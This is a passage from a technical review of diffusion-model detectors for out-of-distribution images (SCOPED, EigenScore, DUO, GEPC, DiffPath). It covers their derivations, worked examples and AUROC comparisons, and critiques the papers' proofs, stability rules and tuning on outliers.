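The identity also requires the inputs and the score to come from the same distribution. Barkley and colleagues use one network, trained on CelebA, for all their image tests. If a network has learned N(0, I) and the inliers come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 in every pixel, the inliers' ratio averages 1.25.

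These gaps weaken the argument for the detector more than the detector itself. Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that raw ratios are not comparable across datasets, noise levels and models, so they fit a kernel density estimate to the inliers' ratios. The detector then works whenever outliers have ratios that are unusual for inliers, even if the usual inlier ratio isn't 1.

### Estimating the trace with random vectors

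A network outputs the score but not its derivatives. A Jacobian–vector product covers only one direction, so an exact trace requires 3,072 of them for a small colour image. SCOPED instead uses an estimator that Michael Hutchinson published in 1989. It takes a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For any square matrix J,

E[vᵀJv] = tr J

because v_i · v_j averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has a trace of 5. The vector (1, 1) gives 7 and the vector (1, −1) gives 3, which average 5. A single vector is often enough for images, since the errors partly cancel over thousands of dimensions. If all 3,072 directions had the same curvature, one vector with normally distributed entries would have a typical error of 2.6%.

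The complete detector works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at timestep 1 and, separately, at timestep 300. The CelebA network divides the noising into 4,000 steps, so about 95% of the signal is left at timestep 300.
2. At each timestep, use one model call to get the score and one Jacobian–vector product to estimate the trace, and compute T.
3. Multiply T by a sign factor, described below.
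4. Compare the result with the inliers' values at the same timestep, using a kernel density estimate.
5. Take the higher of the two resulting novelty scores.

### The sign factor

The factor is the sign of the sum of the score's entries. Barkley and colleagues introduce it to correct an ambiguity, because squaring the norm discards the score's direction while the trace keeps its sign. But the sign of T is not ambiguous, because both of its parts have definite values.

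The factor adds new information. By Tweedie's formula, the sum is positive if denoising would brighten the image overall and negative if it would darken it. In the Gaussian example, the factor splits the familiar inputs into two equally large groups, one with ratios near 1 and the other with ratios near −1. The factor can help when most familiar inputs have one sign and many unfamiliar inputs have the other.

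| Inliers vs outliers | SCOPED | Without sign factor | DiffPath-6D | MSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.602 | 0.998 | 0.910 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.994 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Average of nine pairs | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.918 | 0.928 |

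The factor raises the average AUROC but lowers the AUROC on five of the nine pairs, with the largest drop on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The gain in the average comes almost entirely from distinguishing faces from CIFAR photographs when the faces are the inliers. These results are too mixed to support Barkley and colleagues' claim that the factor is necessary for stable performance on images.

The nine pairs are those Heng and colleagues used, excluding the ones with the Textures dataset. SCOPED reaches its average of 0.892 with two model calls and two Jacobian–vector products, while DiffPath and MSMA each use ten model calls. SCOPED and DiffPath both use the CelebA network, while MSMA uses a separate network for each inlier set. SCOPED does better than DiffPath on four of the nine pairs, including all three with house numbers as inliers.

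With timestep 300 alone, SCOPED still averages 0.884 with half the computation. Choosing, with hindsight, the best timestep for each pair would give 0.944. Barkley and colleagues also apply the ratio to data from simulated robots.

### Posterior covariance

The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, but the curvature in each direction may be more informative. EigenScore measures this using the posterior covariance. The denoised image is the average of all clean images compatible with the noisy one, and the posterior covariance describes how these images spread around that average. Its largest eigenvalues correspond to the directions in which the compatible images differ most.

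The covariance follows from the derivatives of the denoiser, a result that Shoushtari and colleagues credit to a 1961 paper by Koichi Miyasawa. Write x̃ = x + σε for the noisy image and x̂ for the denoised one. Then x̂ is the average of all clean images x with weights proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x̃ − x‖² / 2σ²)

When x̃ moves, the logarithm of each weight changes at the rate (x − x̃)/σ². Rescaling the weights so that they still add up to 1 subtracts the average rate, (x̂ − x̃)/σ², which leaves (x − x̂)/σ². The derivative of the average is therefore

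∂x̂/∂x̃ = E[x(x − x̂)ᵀ | x̃] / σ² = Cov[x | x̃] / σ²

Inserting Tweedie's formula, x̂ = x̃ + σ² · ∇ log p(x̃), gives Miyasawa's identity:

Cov[x | x̃] = σ² · ∂x̂/∂x̃ = σ² · (I + σ² ∇² log p(x̃))

In the earlier example, the familiar data were the numbers −1 and 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 2, and the best denoiser was tanh(x̃/4). Its slope at x̃ = 0 is 1/4, so the identity gives a posterior variance of 4 · 1/4 = 1. This is correct because both numbers are equally likely there and each is at distance 1 from their average. At x̃ = 4, where the clean number was probably 1, the variance falls to 0.42.

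The identity also connects EigenScore to SCOPED. The trace of the posterior covariance is σ² · (D + σ² tr ∇² log p), so SCOPED's denominator contains the same information as the total posterior variance. EigenScore keeps only the largest eigenvalues of this covariance.

### How EigenScore works

Shoushtari and colleagues train a network on the inlier set and expect it to be less certain about the clean version of an outlier than about that of an inlier. They compute the novelty score as follows:

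1. Add noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Choose three random directions v and measure how the denoised image responds to a small step c in each: [x̂(x̃ + cv) − x̂(x̃ − cv)] / 2c. This takes two model calls per direction and no differentiation of the network.
3. Make the three responses perpendicular to each other and of length 1, use them as the new directions, and repeat step 2 several times.
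4. Multiply the length of each final response by σ². This gives the three largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance. Add them up.
5. Repeat with 20 draws of noise at each of several timesteps, and combine the draws, for example by taking their mean.
6. At each timestep, subtract the training images' mean and divide by their standard deviation. The sum over timesteps is the novelty score.

The repetition in step 3 turns the directions towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the denoiser's response is 0.9 along one axis and 0.3 along the other, the direction (1, 1) turns to (3, 1), then (9, 1), then (27, 1). The procedure takes a lot of computation, since one pass through step 2 with five timesteps requires 600 model calls.

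In their experiments, the largest eigenvalues alone work better than the denoising error. With the same settings for every pair, the average AUROC over twelve pairs is 0.840 for the largest eigenvalue, 0.834 for the three largest, and 0.652 for the denoising error.

### Does a denoiser make larger errors on outliers?

A denoiser's average squared error on data from the distribution it has learned equals the average trace of the posterior covariance. Shoushtari and colleagues use this equality to argue that a denoiser trained on inliers must make larger errors on outliers, and that outliers therefore have larger covariances. They base the claim about errors on the identity quoted in the discussion of the complexity corrected ratio, where a divergence is expressed as a difference between denoising errors. However, that identity implies a different inequality from the one required to justify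 the detector.

The example with −1 and 1 shows the difference. Let the outlier be 0, so that the ideal denoiser for outliers always returns 0. With noise of 2, the average squared errors are:

| | Tested on the inliers | Tested on the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier denoiser | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Outlier denoiser | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The inequality compares the errors of two denoisers on the same data. On the outlier, the inlier denoiser's error can't be lower than that of the denoiser made for outliers, and here the two errors are 0.17 and 0. A detector has only the inlier denoiser and compares its errors on inliers and outliers, and in this example the error is lower on the outlier.

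An illustration in the same paper also has this problem, since it compares two networks on one set of images. It applies a CelebA network and a CIFAR-100 network to the same faces and shows that the CIFAR-100 network has larger eigenvalues.

Javid and colleagues, a team that includes Shoushtari, published the comparison that a detector needs in November 2026. It is the two-term sum described earlier, which can now be written out. Let V_in be the average total posterior variance of the inliers, and V_out that of the outliers under their own ideal denoiser. Then

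error on outliers − error on inliers = (V_out − V_in) + σ⁴ · E‖∇ log p − ∇ log q‖²

where p and q are the noised densities of inliers and outliers, and the average is over noised outliers. To derive it, they split the inlier denoiser's error on outliers into two parts. One is V_out, the error that even the outliers' own denoiser makes. The other is the squared distance between the outputs of the two denoisers, which Tweedie's formula converts into a difference between scores.

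In the example, V_out is 0, V_in is 0.80 and the last term, the mismatch between the scores, is 0.17, so the difference is −0.63.

The same thing happens with real images. Javid and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as inlier sets and trained a separate network on SVHN to measure the terms. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage. With SVHN as the outlier set, the denoising error used as a novelty score had an AUROC of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for CIFAR-100.

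Outliers can have a lower denoising error than inliers simply because they have lower contrast. Suppose that the inliers are single pixels with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise also has variance 1. The best denoiser halves its input, and its average squared error for a clean value x is x²/4 + 1/4. This averages 0.50 for the inliers and 0.31 for outliers with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Posterior covariance doesn't help here, because the denoiser has the same slope everywhere, so the posterior variance is 0.50 for every input.

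### Two parallel sheets

Posterior covariance does help when the familiar data form separate groups. In the main example of Javid and colleagues, the inliers lie on two parallel sheets and the outliers lie on the plane halfway between them, with the same spread along the sheets. A one-dimensional version has inliers at −1 and 1 and an outlier at 0. In both cases, strong noise hides which group an input came from, so the denoiser returns a point near the middle.

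The same uncertainty appears in the posterior covariance as a large variance in the direction from one sheet to the other. This variance is largest midway between the sheets, where noised outliers fall more often than noised inliers. Javid and colleagues prove that the average trace of the covariance is higher for outliers than for inliers at every noise level, whereas the denoising error ranks the two groups correctly only when the noise is low enough. The sum of the K largest eigenvalues also ranks them correctly if the Kth largest variance along the sheets is less than a quarter of the squared distance between the sheets.

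An outlier beyond the sheets behaves differently. The table adds one at 3:

| Clean value | Error, σ = 2 | Posterior variance, σ = 2 | Error, σ = 0.5 | Posterior variance, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier at −1 or 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Outlier at 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Outlier at 3 | 6.1 | 0.59 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

The posterior variance is higher for the outlier at 0 than for the inliers at both noise levels, but the difference at σ = 2 is so small that a detector would have to average many draws of noise to detect it. For the outlier at 3, the posterior variance is lower than for the inliers because the posterior is concentrated on the wrong clean value, 1. EigenScore would miss this outlier because it treats only large eigenvalues as a sign of novelty, but the outlier is easy to detect from the denoising error.

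The theorem therefore doesn't show that outliers in general have larger posterior covariances. Javid and colleagues note that any such ordering depends on assumptions about the two distributions.

### Posterior covariance at high noise

Shoushtari and colleagues state a lemma about what happens as the noise grows: every eigenvalue of the posterior covariance approaches σ². They use it to explain why high noise levels and small eigenvalues are uninformative. A Gaussian shows that the lemma is wrong. If the clean data have variance τ² in every direction, the log density of the noised data has second derivatives of −1/(σ² + τ²), and Miyasawa's identity gives

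posterior variance = σ² · (1 − σ²/(σ² + τ²)) = σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²)

As σ grows, the posterior variance tends to τ². With τ = 1 and σ = 10, it is 0.99, while the lemma would wrongly put it near 100. In this limit, the noisy observation provides no information about the clean image, so the uncertainty is the spread of the data.

The last step of the proof is wrong. The earlier steps show that the second derivatives of the log density shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by σ². This implies only that σ² times these derivatives stays bounded, not that it goes to zero. In the Gaussian case, the product tends to −1 and cancels the identity matrix in Miyasawa's formula.

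The lemma is in the October 2025 version of the EigenScore paper. A year later, in *DUO*, Javid and colleagues proved the correct limit for mixtures of Gaussians. As the noise grows, the posterior covariance tends to the covariance of the inlier data, whatever the input. High noise is still useless for EigenScore, but the reason is that each eigenvalue becomes the same for every image, not that the eigenvalues become equal to each other.

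At high noise the denoiser returns the average inlier, so the denoising error approaches the squared distance between the clean image and that average. This distance can still separate two sets of images, but it tends to be small for low-contrast outliers, so they can pass as inliers.

### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, combines the denoising error with a statistic related to EigenScore's. EigenScore measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the noisy image. DUO measures this response at an intermediate layer, in the half of the network that builds up the denoised image.

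The sensitivity of a layer can reveal an outlier that the layer's values don't reveal. In an example from the paper, inliers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outliers between 2 and 2.5. A feature returns x for the inliers and 2(x − 2) for the outliers. The feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups, but its squared slope is 1 for every inlier and 4 for every outlier.

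Javid and colleagues measure an intermediate layer because later layers can weaken the signal. They illustrate this with two eight-dimensional sheets half a unit apart. One of the features is the probability that the input came from the upper sheet. For an input midway between the sheets, this feature has a squared sensitivity of 1/32, compared with 1/50 for each of the eight directions along the sheets, so it is among the three largest. The output multiplies the probability by the distance between the sheets, which reduces its squared sensitivity to 1/128. As a result, the three largest values at the output contain no information about which sheet the input came from.

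A trained network need not compute a feature like the one in this example, so Javid and colleagues choose the layer by experiment. They rotate and flip the inliers and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates these altered images from the originals. In the four dataset pairs they examined most closely, the best intermediate layers separated outliers from inliers more clearly than the output did. With SVHN as the outlier set, the average sensitivity at the output was about the same for outliers as for inliers, or lower.

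The sensitivity of one image is computed in three steps:

1. Add noise to the image and choose 32 random directions of length 1.
2. Move the noisy image by 0.1 forwards and backwards in each direction, and record the difference in the layer's values, divided by 0.2.
3. Stack the 32 responses into a matrix and add up its three largest squared singular values.

DUO does this at three noise levels, which takes 3 · 32 · 2 = 192 model calls. It uses five more calls to measure the denoising error at five levels, for a total of 197. Adding up all 32 values instead of using only the three largest lowers the average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.862.

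### Combining sensitivity with denoising error

DUO standardises both statistics on the inliers, as it does the errors at each timestep. The novelty score is a weighted sum:

γ · z_error + (1 − γ) · z_sensitivity

The weight γ ranges from 0.21 for the CIFAR-10 network to 0.51 for the CelebA network. Javid and colleagues estimate it from the rotated and flipped inliers.

The sum of two statistics can separate outliers from inliers better than either statistic alone. Suppose that the outliers average one standard deviation above the inliers on both statistics, and that the statistics are uncorrelated. With equal weights, the sum then averages 1.41 standard deviations higher for outliers than for inliers. If all the distributions are normal with equal spread, the AUROC rises from 0.76 for either statistic to 0.84 for the sum.

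The main test uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, each as the inlier set against the other three. These are not the same twelve pairs as in the comparison by Heng and colleagues:

| Inliers vs outliers | Error alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
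| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| Average of twelve pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

Sensitivity works when the outliers are house numbers (SVHN), which is where the denoising error fails most badly. The error is better when house numbers are the inliers, because the outliers are then harder to denoise. Combining the two improves the average result, but DUO always treats a low error as a sign of familiarity, so including the error lowers the result on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN. A calibration model that also flagged unusually low errors might avoid this.

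DUO's lead over EigenScore is unlikely to be due to random variation in sampling, since DUO's average AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.005 over five random seeds. The lead comes from pairs other than CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where the two methods have nearly the same AUROC (0.876 for DUO and 0.880 for EigenScore).

In 2025, Shoushtari and colleagues reported a higher average for EigenScore, 0.869, but they had chosen its timesteps separately for each pair, using validation images that included outliers. In their abstract, they reported an improvement of up to 5% over the best earlier detector. For the 2026 conference version, that figure is still 5% on the conference's page but 2% in the abstract in the ML Anthology index. The lower figure fits the DUO comparison, where EigenScore is 0.021 ahead of the next-best earlier method.

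DUO also takes much less compute than EigenScore, which needs 7,000 model calls per image. On the same graphics processor, one image took 0.28 seconds with DUO and 9.48 seconds with EigenScore. DiffPath took 0.29 seconds even though it uses only ten calls, because its calls must run one after another, while most of DUO's can run in parallel.

DUO's advantage was larger on 256 × 256 images. With human faces as inliers and animal faces as outliers, DUO reached an AUROC of 0.999 and EigenScore 0.532. With 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs as inliers, DUO averaged 0.882 against SVHN and Textures, and EigenScore averaged 0.732. Both detectors need a diffusion model trained on the inlier set. Javid and colleagues name this as a limitation when inlier data are scarce or training takes a lot of compute.

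## Choosing and combining noise levels without seeing outliers

Every detector needs a choice of noise levels, and the most informative level depends on the outliers, which the designer hasn't seen. Barkley and colleagues ran SCOPED at ten timesteps separately. With CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, the AUROC followed a different pattern for each kind of outlier:

| Outliers | t = 1 | t = 100 | t = 200 | t = 300 | t = 500 |
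|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.667 | 0.912 | 0.964 | 0.774 | 0.859 |
| CelebA | 0.885 | 0.365 | 0.280 | 0.867 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.768 | 0.545 | 0.756 | 0.460 | 0.485 |

Timestep 200 is the best of the ten for detecting house numbers and the worst for detecting faces, which score as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images at that timestep. A designer who has only CIFAR-10 images can't know which kind of outlier to prepare for.

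### What inliers can and cannot reveal

A theorem in *DUO* makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a detector computes one value per noise level and adds them up with weights w. Let C be the covariance matrix of these values among inliers, and let Δ be the average value of the outliers minus that of the inliers, at each level. The weights that separate the two averages best, measured in inlier standard deviations, are

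w ∝ C⁻¹Δ

Javid and colleagues prove this for two statistics, but the same argument works for any number of them. The designer can estimate C from inliers but needs outliers to estimate Δ.

For example, suppose the values at two noise levels are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1 among inliers, and outliers differ from inliers by 2 at only one level. A designer who knew which level that was would use it alone and get a separation of 2 standard deviations. Without that knowledge, choosing a single level gives a separation of either 2 or 0, while weighting both equally gives 1.41 whichever level the outliers affect.

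### Rules for combining levels

Detectors combine noise levels in four ways. EigenScore and DUO standardise the value at each level and add up the results, so only upward deviations count as novel. SCOPED fits a density to the inliers' values at each level and takes the largest negative log density. GEPC, described below, adds up the negative log densities instead. MSMA fits one joint density to the whole profile.

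Suppose the inliers' standardised values at two levels are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. Three images have these values:

| Rule | A: (3, 0) | B: (2, 2) | C: (1.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised values | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximum of the negative log densities | 4.50 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| Sum of the negative log densities | 4.50 | 4.00 | 2.25 |
| Negative log of the joint density | 12.50 | 2.22 | 11.25 |

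The densities leave out constants that are the same for every image. The average ranks B as the most novel, and the maximum ranks A first. The joint density ranks B as the least novel, because inliers that are high at one level are usually high at the other too. About 11% of inliers are at least as unusual as B. The joint density also detects C, whose values are ordinary separately but rarely occur together. The other three rules can't detect C's unusual combination because they ignore the correlation between levels.

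Whether the sum or the maximum detects an outlier better also depends on how many levels the outlier deviates at. With ten independent levels, an outlier that deviates by 4 standard deviations at one level and by nothing elsewhere has a sum only 1.3 standard deviations above the inliers' average, but its maximum stands out clearly. If an outlier instead deviates by 1 standard deviation at all ten levels, its sum is 3.2 standard deviations above the inliers' average, but its maximum doesn't stand out.

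The maximum also depends on the scale of the values at each level. If the inliers' values have a standard deviation of 1 at one level and 0.01 at another, the negative log densities at the second level are lower by log 100 ≈ 4.6. An image must then be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean at the second level to exceed the value that an average image gets at the first. Summing the negative log densities avoids this, because the difference in scale adds the same constant to every image's score.

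SCOPED may have this problem. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, timestep 1 alone gives an AUROC of 0.885 and timestep 200 alone gives 0.280. Taking the maximum of the two scores gives 0.285, so timestep 1 contributes almost nothing to the combined result.

### What knowledge of the outliers would add

SCOPED's average AUROC is 0.884 when Barkley and colleagues use timestep 300 for every pair, and 0.944 when they pick the best single timestep for each pair with hindsight. Almost all of the gain comes from CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where the AUROC rises from 0.774 to 0.964, and CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where it rises from 0.460 to 0.768. With faces as the inliers, timestep 300 was already the best choice for all three outlier sets.

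Javid and colleagues tried a more realistic kind of help. They chose DUO's network layer and the noise levels for its sensitivity measurement using examples from one outlier set, which was CIFAR-10 for the network trained on faces and CelebA for the other three networks. The average AUROC over twelve pairs rose from 0.897 to 0.920, and on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA it rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The average gain came entirely from the four pairs whose outliers were used to make the choice. On the other eight, the average fell by 0.002.

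Using more noise levels doesn't remove the need to choose them well. When Shoushtari and colleagues increased the number of timesteps in EigenScore from five to ten, the result for CIFAR-100 vs CelebA improved from 0.448 to 0.589, but CIFAR-10 vs SVHN fell from 0.778 to 0.627 and the average fell from 0.834 to 0.808. MSMA's performance, by contrast, hardly changed beyond ten levels. One possible reason is that EigenScore's plain sum gives an uninformative level full weight, while MSMA's joint density can discount it.

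### How GEPC works

In February 2026, *GEPC* introduced both a new statistic and a rule for choosing timesteps from inliers alone. The name stands for group-equivariant posterior consistency. The statistic measures whether the score changes in step with the image when the image is flipped, turned or shifted:

1. Add noise to the image and compute the score.
2. Apply seven operations to the noisy image: no change, a left-right flip, a top-bottom flip, a quarter turn, a half turn, and a shift by one pixel in each direction, with pixels wrapping around the edge.
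3. Compute the score of each altered image and undo the operation on that score.
4. Subtract the original score and take the squared length of the difference. Average this over the seven operations and divide by the squared length of the original score.

For an operation g, the difference is

r = g⁻¹ s(g x_t) − s(x_t)

Suppose an image has two pixels, and a network has learned noised data with a variance of 1 in the left pixel and 0.25 in the right one. The score at (x₁, x₂) is (−x₁, −4x₂), so the image (1, 1) has a score of (−1, −4). A left-right flip doesn't change this image, so the flipped image has the same score, and undoing the flip on that score gives (−4, −1). The difference between the two scores is (−3, 3). Dividing its squared length by that of the original score gives the flip's contribution to the average, 18/17 ≈ 1.06.

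If both pixels had a variance of 1, the difference would be zero for every image, including unfamiliar ones. More generally, when flipping never changes the density of the data, the ideal score flips along with the image at every point in the space. GEPC therefore couldn't detect unfamiliar images using an ideal network trained on perfectly symmetric data. Its signal must come from asymmetries in the base set or from the network's errors.

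The paper expects the network's errors to provide it, because training constrains the network only where the data are dense. All its tests on small photographs use one network trained on CelebA. For such cases the paper offers a separate bound, which says the difference must grow with the distance from the base set's data. The proof is invalid because it squares an inequality whose lower side is never positive. The score s(x) = −x is a counterexample, since it meets the bound's conditions but gives a difference of zero at any distance.

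The paper also gives a Gaussian example to show why symmetry is more informative than the score norm. For data from N(μ, σ²I), when the operation reverses the sign of every pixel, the difference is −2μ/σ², which depends on the mean, unlike the average squared score norm. But like DiffPath's Gaussian example, this one uses a separate ideal model for each distribution. With a single fixed network, the difference is −2μ/σ² for every input, familiar or not, and after step 4 only the score norm varies between inputs.

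### What GEPC responds to

GEPC keeps two timesteps, fits a kernel density estimate to the inliers' values at each, and adds up the negative log densities with weights. This takes 16 model calls. Two of them are redundant, since the original image and the "no change" operation have the same score. The table compares the result with the raw statistic, which counts only high values as novel:

| Inliers vs outliers | GEPC | Raw statistic |
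|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.842 | 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.554 | 0.538 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.911 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Average of nine pairs | 0.908 | 0.500 |

The average of 0.908 lies between SCOPED's 0.892 and DiffPath-6D's 0.918. The raw results contradict the premise that familiar images preserve symmetry and unfamiliar ones break it. Whichever set is treated as familiar, house numbers break the symmetry least, followed by CIFAR-10 images and then faces, even though the network was trained on faces.

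A likely reason is that a network trained on upright faces has learned that eyes belong above mouths, so it should denoise an upside-down face differently from an upright one. It has learned no such rule for house numbers. GEPC still works with faces as the inliers because its calibration model also flags values that are too low.

The paper also applies GEPC to radar images of the sea, using a network trained on photographs of scenes. The inliers are patches of empty water and the outliers contain ships. The AUROC is 0.853 for ships from the same collection as the inliers and 1.000 for ships from another collection, where differences between the collections may have made detection easier. The lower figure can't be right as printed, because the same table gives a false-alarm rate of zero at a detection rate of 95%, which would imply an AUROC of at least 0.95.

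### Is stability on inliers a good guide?

GEPC chooses its timesteps by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the inliers' values divided by their mean. It starts with four candidate timesteps, keeps the two with the lowest coefficients, and weights each by the inverse of its coefficient. DUO uses the same rule to choose three of five noise levels for its sensitivity measurement.

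Javid and colleagues justify the rule by noting that a difference between outliers and inliers is useful only if it is large compared with the variation among inliers. But the coefficient does not measure that difference. Suppose inliers have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 at one level, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at another. The coefficients are 0.05 and 0.20, so the rule selects the first level. If outliers average 101 at the first level and 20 at the second, they are 0.2 standard deviations from the inlier mean at the first level and 5 at the second.

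The coefficient also depends on where zero lies. Adding 1,000 to every value would make any noise level look stable without changing how well that level separates two sets of images.

A level can even be stable because it is uninformative, as happens at very high noise, so Javid and colleagues exclude high noise from DUO's candidates from the start. In their two tests on larger images, the candidates were timesteps 25, 50, 150, 200 and 250, and the rule kept the three noisiest (150, 200 and 250) both times. By contrast, when CIFAR-10 was the inlier set, the best single timestep for detecting CIFAR-100 images and faces was between 25 and 50.

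The GEPC paper reports what happens when the detector keeps more or fewer timesteps. These are the results with equal weights:

| Timesteps kept | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Average of nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.871 | 0.933 | 0.756 | 0.877 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.785 | 0.999 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| 4 (no selection) | 0.758 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.892 |

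Choosing two timesteps by stability improves the average by only 0.017 over using all four, and the single most stable timestep does worse than all four. Weighting by the inverse coefficient makes almost no difference, with an average of 0.908. The stability rule may help avoid erratic levels, but these results are little evidence that it finds the sensitive ones.

### Tuning on outliers

Some published detectors perform as well as they do partly because their designers had seen outliers. In 2025, tuning on outliers raised EigenScore's average AUROC from 0.834 to 0.869, mostly because its AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA rose from 0.448 to 0.700.

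Barkley and colleagues say that Heng and colleagues swept DiffPath's settings on the outlier benchmarks, but how much this improved the results is unclear. The choice of base set mattered more than most settings could, since replacing the ImageNet network with the CelebA one raised DiffPath-6D's average by 0.08. SCOPED and GEPC also use CelebA networks, and Barkley and colleagues cite CelebA's strong performance in earlier work as one reason. Choosing a base set this way lets earlier benchmark results influence the new detector, even if its designers never tune on outliers themselves.

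Barkley and colleagues stress that they chose SCOPED's timesteps using only inliers. They plotted how much of the signal remains at each timestep and picked 300 partly because the curve starts to fall roughly in a straight line there. This criterion is loose, and they computed the curve only for CIFAR-10, although the detector uses the same timesteps for all three inlier sets. The choice was also fortunate, since 300 has the highest average of the ten single timesteps they tested, and 1 and 300 together came second among 25 pairs.

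They describe performance as consistently high across these combinations, but the averages range from 0.776 to 0.897. The choice of the low timestep matters little, because any timestep from 1 to 5 gives at least 0.878 when combined with 300. Replacing 300 with 100 lowers the average to about 0.78.

GEPC has a similar ambiguity. Its paper describes the candidate timesteps as a fixed list, but the list is 5, 15, 136 and 172 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 5, 86, 172 and 332 for CelebA. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The choice of candidates affected the result, because the rule picks 86 and 172 for CelebA, and 86 is only on the CelebA list.

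### Conflicting results for DiffPath

DiffPath-6D averages 0.931 in its own paper, but DiffPath averages 0.784 in the comparison by Javid and colleagues. All twelve DiffPath results in that comparison also appear in the 2025 EigenScore paper, so it is not a new test of DiffPath. The likelihood results that conflict with other papers also appear in the EigenScore paper.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of dataset pairs. The newer set leaves out Textures and adds three pairs with CIFAR-100 as the inlier set, on which DiffPath averages 0.695. On the nine pairs that both papers share, the averages are 0.918 and 0.813. SCOPED and GEPC also do worse in the 2026 comparison than in their own papers:

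| Detector | Own paper, nine pairs | 2026 comparison, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.813 |
| GEPC | 0.908 | 0.856 |
| SCOPED | 0.892 | 0.803 |

DiffPath's results agree to within 0.04 on seven of the nine pairs. The exceptions are CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which falls from 0.910 to 0.729, and SVHN vs CelebA, which falls from 0.979 to 0.328. Without SVHN vs CelebA, DiffPath would average 0.874 in the newer comparison and rank above GEPC.

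Both papers use a network trained on CelebA, so the base set can't explain the drop. But the newer network follows the EDM framework, with continuous noise levels, while the older one uses discrete timesteps.

The resizing also differs. According to Barkley and colleagues, the original protocol shrinks the larger images to the size of the smaller ones, then enlarges both to fit the network, so that both are equally blurred. Javid and colleagues resize everything to 32 × 32. But resizing alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the result for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA hardly changed, from 0.897 to 0.885, and that comparison also involves shrunken faces.

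The reverse pair, CelebA vs SVHN, is more informative. Its AUROC is 0.964 in the newer comparison. Both directions use the same network, so DiffPath's statistics must differ between faces and house numbers. The two tests differ mainly in which dataset the calibration model describes.

A calibration model can work with one dataset as the inliers and fail when the two datasets swap roles. Suppose a statistic has a mean of 0 in both sets, with a standard deviation of 3 for house numbers and 0.5 for faces. With faces as the inliers, most house numbers lie far outside the usual range, and the AUROC is 0.89. With house numbers as the inliers, the faces cluster where the density is highest and look more typical than the house numbers do, so the AUROC is 0.11.

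Something similar may have happened in the newer comparison, either because the EDM network changed the spread of the statistics or because the calibration model had different settings. DiffPathV2, a later variant of the detector, scores 0.883 on SVHN vs CelebA with the same kind of network, which suggests that the network can still be used to separate the two sets. Fitting the original calibration model to the statistics from the EDM network would show whether the different settings caused the result.

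## Novel content or different image statistics

Most of the detectors described so far separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, but this doesn't show that they respond to what the pictures depict. An image can be unfamiliar because it is semantically novel, meaning that it shows something outside the inlier categories, such as a butterfly when the familiar images are the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. It can also differ in low-level properties, which a program can measure without identifying anything in the picture. The most important are smoothness (how little neighbouring pixels differ), contrast (how widely the pixel values spread), colour, and compressibility (how small a file the image fits into).

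The literature calls novel content a semantic shift. Its usual counterpart, a covariate shift, changes the images but leaves their labels correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of going from handwritten to typed characters and from photographs to cartoons.

Most benchmark pairs mix the two because researchers put them together from existing datasets, each with its own cameras, cropping and compression. A new subject then nearly always comes with new image statistics. Only pairs that differ in one respect can show what a detector responds to:

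| | Similar low-level statistics | Different low-level statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects | CIFAR-10 vs more of CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs its photographic negatives |
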